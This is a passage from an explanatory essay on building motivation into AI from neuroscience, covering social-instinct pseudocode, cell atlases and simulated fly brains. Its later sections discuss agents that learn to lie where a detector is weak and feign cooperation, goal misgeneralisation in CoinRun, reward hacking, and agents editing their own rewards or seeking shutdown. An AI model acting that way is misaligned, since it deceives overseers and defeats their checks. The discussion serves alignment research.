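| A rival is in pain | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | +0.24 |
| The neighbour has recovered | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent thinks about something else | – | – | – | 0 |

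The last two rows have the same reward, so the agent gains as much by ignoring the neighbour as by helping. Byrnes regards this as a correct prediction about people, who look away from suffering and burn out in jobs that expose them to a lot of it. He lists several ways to escape the unpleasantness, and each corresponds to a variable in the code. A person can avoid thinking about the sufferer or see them as less than human (`reflex`), decide that the sufferer is an enemy (`friend`) or unimportant (`stakes`), or convince themselves that the sufferer is fine (`theirs`).

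Byrnes wonders why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety keeps a person's attention on the problem, that love and other drives contribute, and that people like to think of themselves as compassionate. The code includes none of these, so an AI with only this reward function might learn to look away from suffering.

Sympathy reward also has no term for what the other person wants. It favours slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink if that would work. Byrnes thinks a different effect of the same circuit usually stops people from doing such things.

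### Approval reward

The reflex is strongest when someone makes eye contact, turns to face the agent or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about the agent. The program doesn't check for this, but reinforcement learning assigns value to whatever the agent was thinking about when the reward arrived. The agent therefore learns to want people to feel good about it, as well as to want them to feel good in general.

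Byrnes splits the circuit's output into four kinds of reward. The four categories label common situations, and the brain doesn't need a separate circuit for each.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: the agent wants them to be happy | Approval reward: the agent wants them to like it |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: the agent wants them to suffer | Provocation reward: the agent wants to pick a fight |

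*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) traces much of human behaviour to approval reward. People seek credit and avoid blame because those who benefit from an action tend to feel good about whoever did it. They also seek prestige and follow the norms of people they care about, which is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Imagining a friend's approval gives a weaker form of this reward, which Byrnes identifies with pride. He guesses that some people imagine such approval 10,000 times a day.

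If one circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval, people who have a lot of one should have a lot of the other, but in Byrnes's experience they often don't. He attributes the difference to when the circuit fires. Someone who barely reacts to a stranger across the street but reacts strongly to eye contact will get most of the circuit's reward while being watched, and so will learn to care more about approval. If so, people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion. Byrnes says he has not checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

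One reader of *Social drives 2* doubted that approval reward could explain why people punish harmless violations of norms, such as bad fashion. The reader argued that punishing someone wins approval only if onlookers already see punishment as a sign of good values, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that it starts with ordinary anger. If Alice wants pizza for dinner and her sister pushes for sushi, Alice comes to see her sister as an enemy and gets angry. After many such episodes, everyone learns that people get angry about things they dislike. Someone can then impress an admirer of baggy jeans by mocking skinny ones.

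The reply is plausible, but it relies on the friend-or-enemy variable changing at the right moment, and Byrnes says he hasn't worked out in detail how it changes. The function `friend_or_enemy` is the largest gap in the program. Byrnes suggests that people who make good things happen gradually move towards "friend", and that many other inborn circuits also affect the result. Until someone specifies those circuits, a programmer has to invent the part that determines whom the agent cares about.

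### What the neurons could settle

Byrnes wants to describe social instincts in readable pseudocode, but he also wants much more data about cells. He thinks the friend-or-enemy variable consists of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, like the hunger and fullness neurons of the hypothalamus. As far as he knows, nobody has identified these two groups yet. They may be among the hundreds of small, unstudied groups in the hypothalamus.

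Here, neuron-level detail would serve as evidence for choosing between possible programs. Byrnes proposes starting with an inborn detector, such as the one for faces, tracing where its outputs go, and studying each target as a candidate for the social attention reflex. He also calls for a complete connectome, which he thinks researchers could produce for a mouse within years and perhaps for a human before anyone builds human-level AI.

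Byrnes's earlier examples suggest that a connectome would not be enough. Researchers have had a connectome of the crustacean neurons for decades. He also quotes *The Idea of the Brain*, a history of neuroscience, on a fruit fly circuit that detects motion. Researchers published its wiring in 2017, including which connections excite and which inhibit, and still could not tell which of two old models was right. A wiring map might reveal a path from the face detector to the hypothalamus, but it would not show that a predictor stops learning when that path is active. To find that out, researchers would have to record from the cells or switch them off, as in the work on hunger and thirst.

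### Whether the brain learns from reward in this way

Byrnes's reward function takes the learner's own concepts as input, as well as what happens in the world. He considers this an important difference from almost every reward function in AI research. A reader objected that if thinking "she is in pain" is unpleasant, an efficient learner should stop having the thought, either by unlearning the link between her pain and its own or by forgetting whatever knowledge led to the thought.

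Byrnes replies that reward doesn't train everything. The predictors learn from the Steering Subsystem's reactions, and only at certain times. People's beliefs come from a process that predicts what will happen next, whether or not the prediction is pleasant. Reward influences what people do and what they pay attention to, so they can avoid a painful thought, but they can't just decide to believe that Sally is happy.

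Songbirds provide some evidence that brains compute reward from learned content. According to an Asterisk article about Byrnes's work, a young bird memorises an older bird's song, and some of its dopamine neurons respond to how closely its own notes match the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The reward therefore depends on both what the bird has learned and its social situation. But the bird is comparing its own song with a memory, which is very different from reading another animal's feelings.

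The account of how people read feelings could still be right even if this view of reward is wrong. The detectors and predictors don't require reinforcement learning, so only the last line of the program, and the argument for approval reward that depends on it, would need replacing.

### Whether the cortex learns from scratch

The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is more important to the theory, because without it the grounding problem would be easier to solve. If people were born with neurons that represented another person's pain, the genome could wire those neurons directly to a distress circuit. Byrnes acknowledges that a critic could instead conclude from the difficulty of grounding that the cortex does not learn from scratch.

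The usual evidence against learning from scratch is that newborns can already do a lot, including turning towards faces. Byrnes attributes such abilities to the brainstem, and the unusual variety of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem fits his view that much of the inborn detail is there. He also accepts that the genome determines roughly which area of the cortex handles vision and which handles hearing, but this would not be enough for social instincts. Hearing that Xiu finds you attractive may call for a very different reaction from hearing that Fang does, even though both thoughts use the same kinds of information in the same areas of the cortex.

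That example is persuasive about particular people, whom the genome can't anticipate, but less so about a general concept such as "someone is in pain", which our ancestors needed in every generation. Byrnes defends his solution partly by saying that, given the rest of his model, he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. Anyone who doubts that the cortex starts out unlabelled has little reason to accept the theory on that basis.

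### What could refute it

Several apparent tests of Byrnes's programme can't show whether it is right. Rats will free a trapped companion only if they are friendly with it, which fits the programme well, but Byrnes points out that they might just find the sound of a happy rat rewarding. A reader suggested that, if the theory is right, someone who saw no human faces for months should lose their sympathy, because the cortex's concepts would drift away from what the predictors had learned. Byrnes replied that this does not firmly follow from the theory, because the drift might be much slower.

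The theory implies that social instincts can respond directly only to what someone seems to feel, not to what they see or think. This is because the Steering Subsystem has signals for pain and arousal but none for particular things a person might see or think about, such as a saxophone. An inborn reaction to another person's beliefs, independent of any feeling, would count against the theory.

The theory also implies that seeing a person briefly reduces attention to one's own body. An experimenter could test this by applying faint warmth to participants' skin just after showing them either a face or an equally eye-catching object. If the theory is right, participants should miss the warmth more often after the face. If they didn't, that would cast serious doubt on the step that lets the Steering Subsystem distinguish other people's feelings from one's own.

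A third experiment could distinguish sympathy from a liking for happy squeaks. A rat would learn that pressing a lever feeds a companion, and the experimenter would then put the companion behind soundproof glass that also blocks smells. If squeaks are the reward, the rat should gradually stop pressing, as the mice did when eating no longer quietened their hunger neurons. If the belief that the companion is content is itself rewarding, the rat should keep pressing for much longer.

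So far, Byrnes has revised the theory mostly by thinking about it. He used to think that people want someone's approval in proportion to how much they admire that person, and now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake. In June 2026 he added a note to *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, one of his earlier accounts of the subject, saying that very little of it was still worth reading. The revisions seem to be improvements, but because Byrnes changed the theory to fit everyday experience, that fit is weak evidence for it.

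### Whether anyone has built it

Byrnes does not report a working implementation in the 2026 version. According to the Asterisk article, which is favourable to the theory, its biology and algorithms are both still incomplete. On the program test, the theory does better than a verbal description of sympathy because it specifies its parts, what each one receives and when each one learns. A programmer would still have to invent the friend-or-enemy function and build a learner with humanlike concepts of feelings. Byrnes has told a reader that he prefers not to discuss some details of the brain's learning algorithms in public, so he may not supply everything that is missing.

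Yoshida and Man have already run a simpler relative of the program, a food-sharing agent that used its own states to learn how to read its partner's expressions. In Byrnes's terms, the agent had a fixed friend setting of 0.5 and no enemies, and it did not need a reflex to signal when it was reading someone else. Researchers could add the missing parts one at a time. They could start by letting the part of the agent that reads expressions keep learning from the agent's own body while the agent looks at its partner, and see whether the agent stops sharing its food.

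## Building from the biology: cell atlases and simulated nervous systems

Byrnes wants readable rules that describe what the hypothalamus and brainstem do, and he has had to guess many of them. Researchers could avoid some of the guessing by cataloguing the cells in these regions, mapping their connections and simulating the result. This would take a lot of work, but it might be the only option if motivation consists mostly of special cases that no short theory can summarise.

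### Where the brain keeps its variety

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) makes a case for this view using recent atlases of the mouse brain. To build an atlas, researchers measure which genes are active in millions of individual cells and group cells with similar patterns into types. The atlases contain thousands of types across the whole brain, with the greatest variety in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but mostly repeat the same few types. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially varied, and one estimated that it might contain 1,000 types.

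Chen and Macosko describe the relation between the number of neurons in a region, N, and the number of cell types, T, as a power law:

T = a × N^b

The number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons in the regions of Byrnes's Learning Subsystem, where b is below 1, and faster in those of the Steering Subsystem, where b is above 1. With made-up exponents of 0.2 and 1.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have 1.6 times as many types in the Learning Subsystem and 16 times as many in the Steering Subsystem.

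They infer that evolution expands the two subsystems differently. The human lineage doubled the size of its cortex relative to chimpanzees in about six million years, mostly by making more of the same cells, whereas new inborn behaviour requires new kinds of cell. This is plausible, but the atlases compare regions within one animal, so they don't show that regions gained cell types as they grew. An exponent above 1 also can't hold indefinitely, because a region can't have more cell types than neurons.

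Byrnes's "business logic" explains the variety. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit to contract dozens of muscles in the right order while taking account of breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. An engineer couldn't derive how to do this from a general principle, so the details had to evolve. The cell counts are independent support for Byrnes's theory, but Chen and Macosko's interpretation of them is not, because they credit him with inspiring their framework and helping with the writing.

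AI developers have scaled up the equivalent of the Learning Subsystem and then adjusted its behaviour using a reward model based on people's judgements. Chen and Macosko suggest that alignment may be difficult partly because AI systems lack the many opposing drives that evolution built into animals. If they are right, researchers would need to characterise thousands of cell types to find out what is missing.

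### How many of the cell types are motives?

Swallowing is a good example of business logic, but it doesn't illustrate motives well because an animal swallows in response to food in its mouth. An AI without a throat doesn't need the circuit. The same is true of the circuits that control breathing and many other bodily functions.

The retina also has dozens of types of neuron, including one that responds to upward movement, and none of them gives an animal a goal. A large number of cell types therefore suggests that evolution has built in many specialised computations, but it doesn't show how many of them are motives.

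Several cell types can also serve one motive, as they do for thirst. Chen and Macosko report that hundreds of cell populations in the Steering Subsystem have receptors for GLP-1, a hormone that reduces appetite. If each population counted as a separate drive, there would be many more drives than things the animal wants.

Still, the list of motives seems longer than the two or three needs in most simulations. Stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch, nausea, a feeling of suffocation or a state resembling loneliness. In people, stimulating the hypothalamus or midbrain has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. It has also produced déjà vu, which is hard to interpret as a motive.

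Researchers could separate motives from reflexes by stimulating each cell type and seeing what the animal learns. Stimulating a cell that controls a reflex produces a particular movement, while stimulating one that carries a motive should also lead the animal to learn new actions that start or stop the stimulation. The test would not always give a clear answer. For example, mice avoided stimulation of their hunger neurons but did not learn to press a lever to stop it.

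The fruit fly gives a rough idea of how many teaching signals a small brain needs. According to Asterisk, it has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning. Each kind can respond to a combination of internal states and external cues. A reward function with 20 such terms would be complicated, but an engineer could write it down.

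### A fly brain in two equations

Shiu and colleagues did not have to decide which of the fly's cells were motives, because they simulated every neuron in the map that volunteers and researchers had checked. Each neuron follows the same two equations:

du/dt = (g − u) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Here u is the neuron's voltage in millivolts above its resting level, g is the input it is still receiving, and time is in milliseconds. When an excitatory neuron fires, it raises g in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 for every synapse between them. An inhibitory neuron lowers g by the same amount per synapse. A neuron fires when u reaches 7, then returns to rest and pauses for 2.2 milliseconds.

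Solving the equations shows that one synapse raises the neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, because the input fades before the voltage can fully respond. About 162 excitatory synapses have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

The wiring comes from measurement, but much of the rest is inferred or assumed.

| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of synapses between two neurons | Electron microscope images |
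| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | A prediction of the chemical it releases |
| Voltages and time delays | Earlier recordings and models, with the same values for every neuron |
| Effect of one synapse | Tuned so that sugar produces a strong response in the feeding motor neuron |
| Activity without any input | Assumed to be zero |
| Gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) | Left out |

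Because of the tuning, the motor neuron's strong response to sugar is partly built in. The more informative results show which neurons carry the signal and what happens when an experimenter interferes with them.

### What the fly model predicted about feeding

Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one at a time, and then used light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the 95 types predicted to have no effect. The model's overall accuracy was 95%, but always predicting no effect would have scored 87%. Still, finding 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm is a good result for a model that wasn't trained on the task.

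The model also contradicted earlier work, which had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, although they could not fully suppress it when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments in flies confirmed both predictions. The model's result depends on its assumption that neurons releasing glutamate are inhibitory. When the researchers made them excitatory instead, the suppression disappeared.

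Two failures show how the simplifications limit the model. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom probably works by silencing another neuron that inhibits the feeding circuit. Neurons in the model are silent until excited, so Phantom had no activity to suppress. The model also underestimated the importance of a neuron called Usnea. Blocking a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea had the same effect on flies as silencing the neuron. This suggests that Usnea communicates through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

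### Hunger as a setting from outside

The equations contain no variable for hunger. To simulate a hungry fly, a user could make its sugar-sensing neurons fire faster, since hunger amplifies the taste signal near its source. Thirst similarly adjusts the water-sensing neurons.

After that, the signals largely share a route. At matched strengths, sugar activated 377 neurons in the model and water activated 391, and 250 of these were the same. An engineer could summarise the arrangement roughly as

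tendency to feed = hunger × taste of sugar + thirst × taste of water

The wiring map supports the idea of a shared feeding system, but researchers still have to supply the values of hunger and thirst and decide how they change after a meal. Keramati and Gutkin wrote their equations for this purpose. A neuron-level model of a hungry fly would therefore need a functional model of hunger, unless researchers also simulated the body's nutrients and the cells that detect them.

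### Signals missing from the wiring diagram

Many of the signals that change an animal's motivation don't travel through synapses, so a map of synapses doesn't show their routes. Neuropeptides, which are small chains of amino acids, can drift from the neuron that releases them to any nearby cell with the right receptor. Hormones travel further, through the blood.

The fly equations show how much this could matter. Suppose a neuron receives 120 synapses from sugar-sensing cells that all fire at once. It needs 162 to fire, so it stays silent. If a neuropeptide released during hunger makes each synapse 40% more effective, the same input counts as 168 synapses and the neuron fires, even though the wiring map hasn't changed.

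The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the best place to study the problem, because it has only 302 neurons and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) uses data on gene activity to map likely routes for neuropeptides and for monoamines such as dopamine and serotonin. Most of this signalling happens outside the synaptic wiring. The monoamine network is star-shaped, with a few neurons broadcasting to many others.

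*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) added biochemical tests of which neuropeptides activate which receptors. Its draft map shows a dense, decentralised network. Several of the most connected neurons had been little studied and seem to specialise in releasing neuropeptides. A researcher who ranked neurons by their synapses could easily have overlooked them.

The map still shows only which cells could signal to which, not how much neuropeptide a cell releases when the worm is hungry, how far the neuropeptide spreads or how long it lasts. Those quantities determine how a motive rises and fades, and a modeller would have to measure or guess them.

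A model copied from one species may also be a poor guide to another. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* compared related worm species with the same types of neuron. Their neuropeptide signalling differed significantly, and the receptors differed more than the neuropeptides. One type of neuron produced a particular neuropeptide in *C. elegans* but not in the other species examined.

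A wiring map also gives researchers little information about learning. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, point out that most connectomes record which cells connect but not how strong each connection is. Researchers can estimate strength only roughly from the size of a synapse. To model how an animal learns and remembers where to find food, they would also need the rule that changes the strengths, which a single snapshot can't supply.

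These gaps are a particular problem for copying motivation, because the missing signals are often the ones that carry information about what the animal needs. The fly model could predict much of a feeding reflex from wiring alone, but hunger also depends on chemical signals that wiring leaves out, such as the neuropeptide that gives AgRP neurons their name and the hormones that reach the brain through the blood.

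### Putting the brain in a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly controlled by a version of Shiu and colleagues' model. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, then carries on and begins to eat. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Carboncopies objected to such claims and called for agreed measures of success.

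Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. A few output neurons set commands such as "turn" or "walk forward".
4. Separate controllers turn these commands into movements of the body, which has 87 joints.

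The team trained the walking controllers to imitate real flies, so the realistic steps don't come from the connectome. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons running from the brain towards the body. The program uses only a handful of them, and the team chose by hand how strongly each of these affects the body. A separate model of the fly's visual system feeds into the simulated brain, but the company calls its effects "decorative" because they barely change what the simulated fly does.

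The simulated fly largely lacks hunger, satiety, hormones and learning, although its walk towards the food looks like the behaviour of a hungry animal. The published description includes no rule that would make the fly stop eating because it is full. Keramati and Gutkin's agent does stop eating for that reason, even though it has no neurons.

Two weeks after the company's announcement, The Transmitter reported a pointed response, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers attached a worm's connectome to a fly's body and sent signals from the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. Although worms have no legs, the combined creature walked very much like a real fly.

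Brunton and colleagues conclude that realistic behaviour is weak evidence for a realistic brain, because the trained network can compensate for almost any wiring. They expect a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's. The journal's reviewers found the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more analysis.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Eon's fly, which connects known sensory neurons to output neurons with known effects. Its connectome may well influence when the fly turns, grooms or eats. One could test this by shuffling the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did in their original model, and seeing whether the virtual fly still reaches its food. If it did, the hand-chosen links and trained controllers would be mostly responsible for that behavior.

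Researchers now have nearly complete connectomes of the fly's nerve cord as well as its brain, and Eon Systems suggests adding the cord to its model. This would replace some of the trained controllers with circuits mapped from the fly, which would improve the model's account of how a fly walks more than its account of why it walks.

### Simulated animals as test subjects for AI safety

Interest in such simulations among AI safety researchers goes back several years. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, proposed simulating a worm, a fly and a zebrafish, which has about ten million neurons, while other researchers studied the origins of human values. They suggested one possible division of those values:

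- reward systems that people share with other mammals, including play, fear, grief and care;
- human elaborations of them, such as gift giving and membership of groups;
- the results of thousands of years of reflection and culture.

Sarma and colleagues argue that an AI that began with this knowledge could learn people's values from fewer examples and would therefore make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. They also wanted to give simulated animals the kinds of safety test that researchers use on artificial agents. One such test checks for reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to earn reward without doing what the designer wanted. They compare reward hacking to addiction, and suggest finding out which animals are most susceptible, then adding parts to the simulated brain that make it less susceptible.

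Researchers can't run this test on current fly simulations because the simulations don't learn from reward. A suitable simulation would need a working mushroom body and dopamine neurons that change its connections. Researchers could then give the virtual fly a switch that activates one kind of dopamine neuron and see whether the fly neglects its food. They would also have to run the experiment on real flies, since the simulated fly might become addicted only because of a mistake in the model.

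This is a sensible use of detailed biology, because a simulation allows changes that are impossible in a living animal. But a remedy that worked in a fly might not work in a language model. Sarma and colleagues expect some lessons to carry over because even insects share many chemical motivational systems with mammals. That is a better reason to expect similarities between animals than between animals and AI.

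A more ambitious proposal is to simulate a whole human brain. Its supporters argue that a sufficiently faithful copy would have human values, even if nobody knew which details produced them. Mineault and colleagues take the idea seriously but describe large obstacles. They estimate that mapping a human brain with current electron microscopy would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion. Newer optical methods might reduce the cost to below $1 billion and make a map possible in less than ten years, but the map would still lack much of the information needed to simulate the brain.

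Successfully copying the human brain would also reproduce human faults. Mineault and colleagues note that people wage war and favour their own groups, and that even identical twins can lead very different lives. They therefore prefer to copy only selected features of the brain, such as cooperation.

### Inferring the brain's reward function

Selective copying requires knowing what the brain's rewards are. Mineault and colleagues discuss inferring them from behaviour, brain structure and recordings of neural activity. Each source leaves gaps that the others might fill.

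Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, but many reward functions can explain the same choices. An animal that always chooses water over food might value water twice as much or twenty times as much, or it might dislike the food. The method also has to assume something about how rationally the animal behaves.

Recordings from dopamine neurons could narrow the possibilities. Many of these neurons seem to signal a prediction error, the difference between what the animal gets and what it expected:

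δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) is the value of the situation the animal was in, and V(s′) is the value of the one it is in now. Rearranging gives

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

Suppose the prediction error, δ, is 0.2. If the animal had expected 0.5 and expects no further reward, the reward was 0.7. A researcher who thought the animal had expected only 0.3 would instead calculate a reward of 0.5. Mineault and colleagues add that δ is also hard to measure, because dopamine signals vary between cells and depend on the animal's internal state.

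Even perfect measurements of δ would leave the reward rule ambiguous. Under a rule based on relief, reward is the fall in drive, as Keramati and Gutkin propose. Under a rule based on discomfort, a hungry animal receives a small penalty of (1 − γ) × drive at every step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an animal with a drive of 16 has learned that its next meal will lower the drive to 4 and the one after that to 0. The table shows what happens if the first meal arrives one step late.

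| | Relief | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward the animal expected | 15.6 | −0.4 |
| Reward during the delay | 0 | −1.6 |
| Prediction error | −1.56 | −1.56 |

The errors match because the difference in reward cancels out the difference in expectations. Once the animal has learned accurate values, the errors match for every other event too. The two rules also favour the same behaviour, so neither watching the animal nor recording its prediction errors could show which rule its brain uses.

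Researchers might find cells that signal reward separately from expectation by tracing the inputs to the dopamine neurons. They could then record those cells during the delay to see whether they stay at baseline, as the relief explanation predicts, or signal a penalty. Finding the cells would take detailed biology, but the answer could be written in one line of a program.

Mineault and colleagues also consider a less direct method, training artificial networks on different objectives and seeing which network's activity most resembles the brain's. So far it hasn't been precise enough to identify the brain's objective. On nine vision datasets, scores for similarity to the brain stayed roughly flat for six years. In one study of language, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English matched the brain activity of English speakers equally well. A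 good match therefore doesn't show that the brain has the same objective as the network.

### Copying a motive and editing it

The rules for relief and discomfort also show why a successful copy may not be safe to change. Suppose an engineer builds either rule into a robot, and the robot behaves just as the animal did. The engineer adds an off switch that the robot can press, after which it receives no further rewards or penalties. If the robot is stuck without food at a drive of 16, the relief rule gives it a total of 0 whether or not it presses the switch. The discomfort rule gives it −16 if it stays on and 0 if it switches itself off, so it has a strong reason to press the switch. The engineer could not have predicted this difference from the animal's behaviour, because both rules reproduce it.

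A faithful copy of a circuit also keeps rules that suit an environment that no longer exists. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. Chen and Macosko report that climate change has pushed the two out of step, yet the caribou still migrate by day length. Copying the circuit alone would reproduce this mistake, but an engineer who knew what the rule was for could replace day length with temperature.

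A copy can, however, help researchers reach that understanding. Shiu and colleagues silenced each of the 200 neurons that responded most to sugar in the copy and measured the effect on feeding, which would be slow to do in living flies. They found 47 neurons that responded to sugar and could trigger feeding, but only 14 of these were also necessary for it. Silencing a single neuron generally had less effect when the sugar signal was strong. Deleting cells to remove a motive might therefore work when the signal is weak and fail when it is strong.

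Doctors already change human motives without understanding every cell involved. Drugs that act on GLP-1 receptors have shown promise against addiction, and Chen and Macosko attribute this to the drugs' effects on many populations of neurons at once. Researchers found these drugs without a connectome, and a map of synapses would leave out the chemical signal they work through.

Asterisk suggests that researchers could also find useful edits by comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, since evolution has in effect already edited one motive while leaving much of the brain unchanged. The worm comparison suggests that researchers should compare receptors as well as wiring, because two animals with the same neurons may differ mainly in which chemical signals those neurons can detect.

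## Whether an agent trained on a drive comes to want what was meant

Even if an engineer copied an animal's exact reward function into an agent, the agent would still have to learn what to want, and it could learn to want something the engineer did not intend.

Byrnes has a simple example in *Reward Function Design*. A programmer who wants an honest agent penalises it for lying:

```
if lie_detected(action):
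    reward = reward - 10
```

Code that penalizes lying can only respond to the lies it detects, so a programmer who only wanted to punish getting caught would write the same code. Suppose a successful lie is worth 2 units of reward. If the detector catches a fraction p of lies, the average reward for lying is 2 − 10p, which is positive whenever p is below 20%. An agent that can tell where the detector is weak will learn to lie there and be honest elsewhere.

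Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He argues that a capable agent trained on such a function will eventually come to see breaking rules in secret as good, and will pretend to cooperate while it looks for opportunities to break them.

People don't seem to learn this lesson so thoroughly. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who visits him every day with an offer that nobody else will know about. On the first day, he can prevent 100,000 cases of HIV by putting a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and he accepts. By the tenth day, the offer is a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for a planet of happy aliens, and he refuses. On his account of social instincts, the thought of hurting the aliens is itself unpleasant, which deters him even if nobody will find out. A reward function with access to an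 agent's thoughts might similarly penalise the intention to lie, but the agent might then learn to lie without having the thoughts that the function detects.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The lie detector's mistakes lead to reward hacking, which Byrnes also calls specification gaming. A second problem, goal misgeneralisation, can arise even when the reward function makes no mistakes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

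Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 units of reward for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The game generated new levels at random, so the agent could not memorise a route, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

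The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent still dodged enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had earned as much reward in training as going for the coin. The reward function was correct throughout and would have given the agent 10 units for the coin wherever it was.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared. Small changes to the agent's experience made a large difference, even though the reward stayed the same.

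When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept heading for that corner until they varied the cheese's position over quite a large area. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had not distinguished colour from shape, so the choice depended on which feature was easier for the network to learn.

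A third game shows how something useful only as a means can become a goal. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all. It sometimes even tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. Yoshida's simulated animals may have made the same kind of mistake when they went for blue balls that no longer contained mostly blue nutrient.

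Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's two learned parts, a value function called the critic and an actor that chose the moves. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. To test whether the actor's moves matched these values, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic gave the highest value to standing in front of the wall.

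| Part of the agent | What it favoured |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Getting the coin |
| Critic | Being at the end wall |
| Actor | Moving right |

The question "What does the agent want?" therefore has three possible answers, and the programmer wrote only the first. The actor's choice is the one that matters for the goal test because it determines what the agent does.

### Turner's argument that reward isn't the goal

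Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people misunderstand what reward does. In his view, reward reinforces whatever thoughts and habits led to it, and there is no general reason to expect the agent to want the reward itself. The basic update in many reinforcement learning algorithms is roughly

change in a tendency = learning rate × reward × the tendency's influence on the action

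Suppose a CoinRun agent has one tendency to move right and another to approach coins, and each has an influence of 0.5 on the move that reaches the coin. With a reward of 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, both tendencies grow by 0.05. The reward only sets the size of the change. The agent doesn't need to observe the reward or have any concept of it.

An agent could therefore become very good at earning reward while caring only about coins, or only about moving right. Turner adds that an intelligent agent might deliberately avoid some rewards. If it cared about coins and realised that the reward for pressing a button would train it to care about the button, it would have a reason not to press it.

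Many people avoid addictive drugs. Byrnes points out that the brain's reward function would favour taking the drug, but the value function assigns the plan a low value. Some people with an alcohol problem go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. In effect, they edit their own reward function. That seems wise from the person's point of view, but it would worry a programmer who had written the reward function, because an agent that edits its own rewards is hard to predict.

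Human examples support Turner's argument only modestly, since people may also learn in ways that have little to do with reward. The update rule supports it better, and the CoinRun result fits the rule well. But the rule alone doesn't determine which tendencies will grow fastest, and wanting reward could be one of them.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A tendency can spread even when the reward function doesn't include it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small simulation where the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer. Suppose 20% of a model's answers have a confident tone, and a grader that doesn't reward confidence itself passes 60% of those but only 40% of the rest. If the model learned only from answers that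 passed, 27% of its answers would sound confident after one round and, if the pass rates stayed the same, 94% would after ten.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applies the same reasoning to motivations. Its "behavioral selection model" treats a motivation as a pattern in the AI that makes it more likely to choose actions it believes will lead to a particular result, such as coins or high reward. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. In a game that rewards collecting coins, training would strengthen both coin-seeking and reward-seeking, but only reward-seeking would still guide the AI's choices in a game without coins.

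This suggests that variety in training could favour reward-seeking. If an agent is rewarded for 1,000 attempts at a single task, training could strengthen both a habit suited to that task and a general habit of working out what earns reward 1,000 times each. If the attempts are spread evenly over 50 tasks, each specialised habit is strengthened only 20 times, while the general one could still be strengthened 1,000 times.

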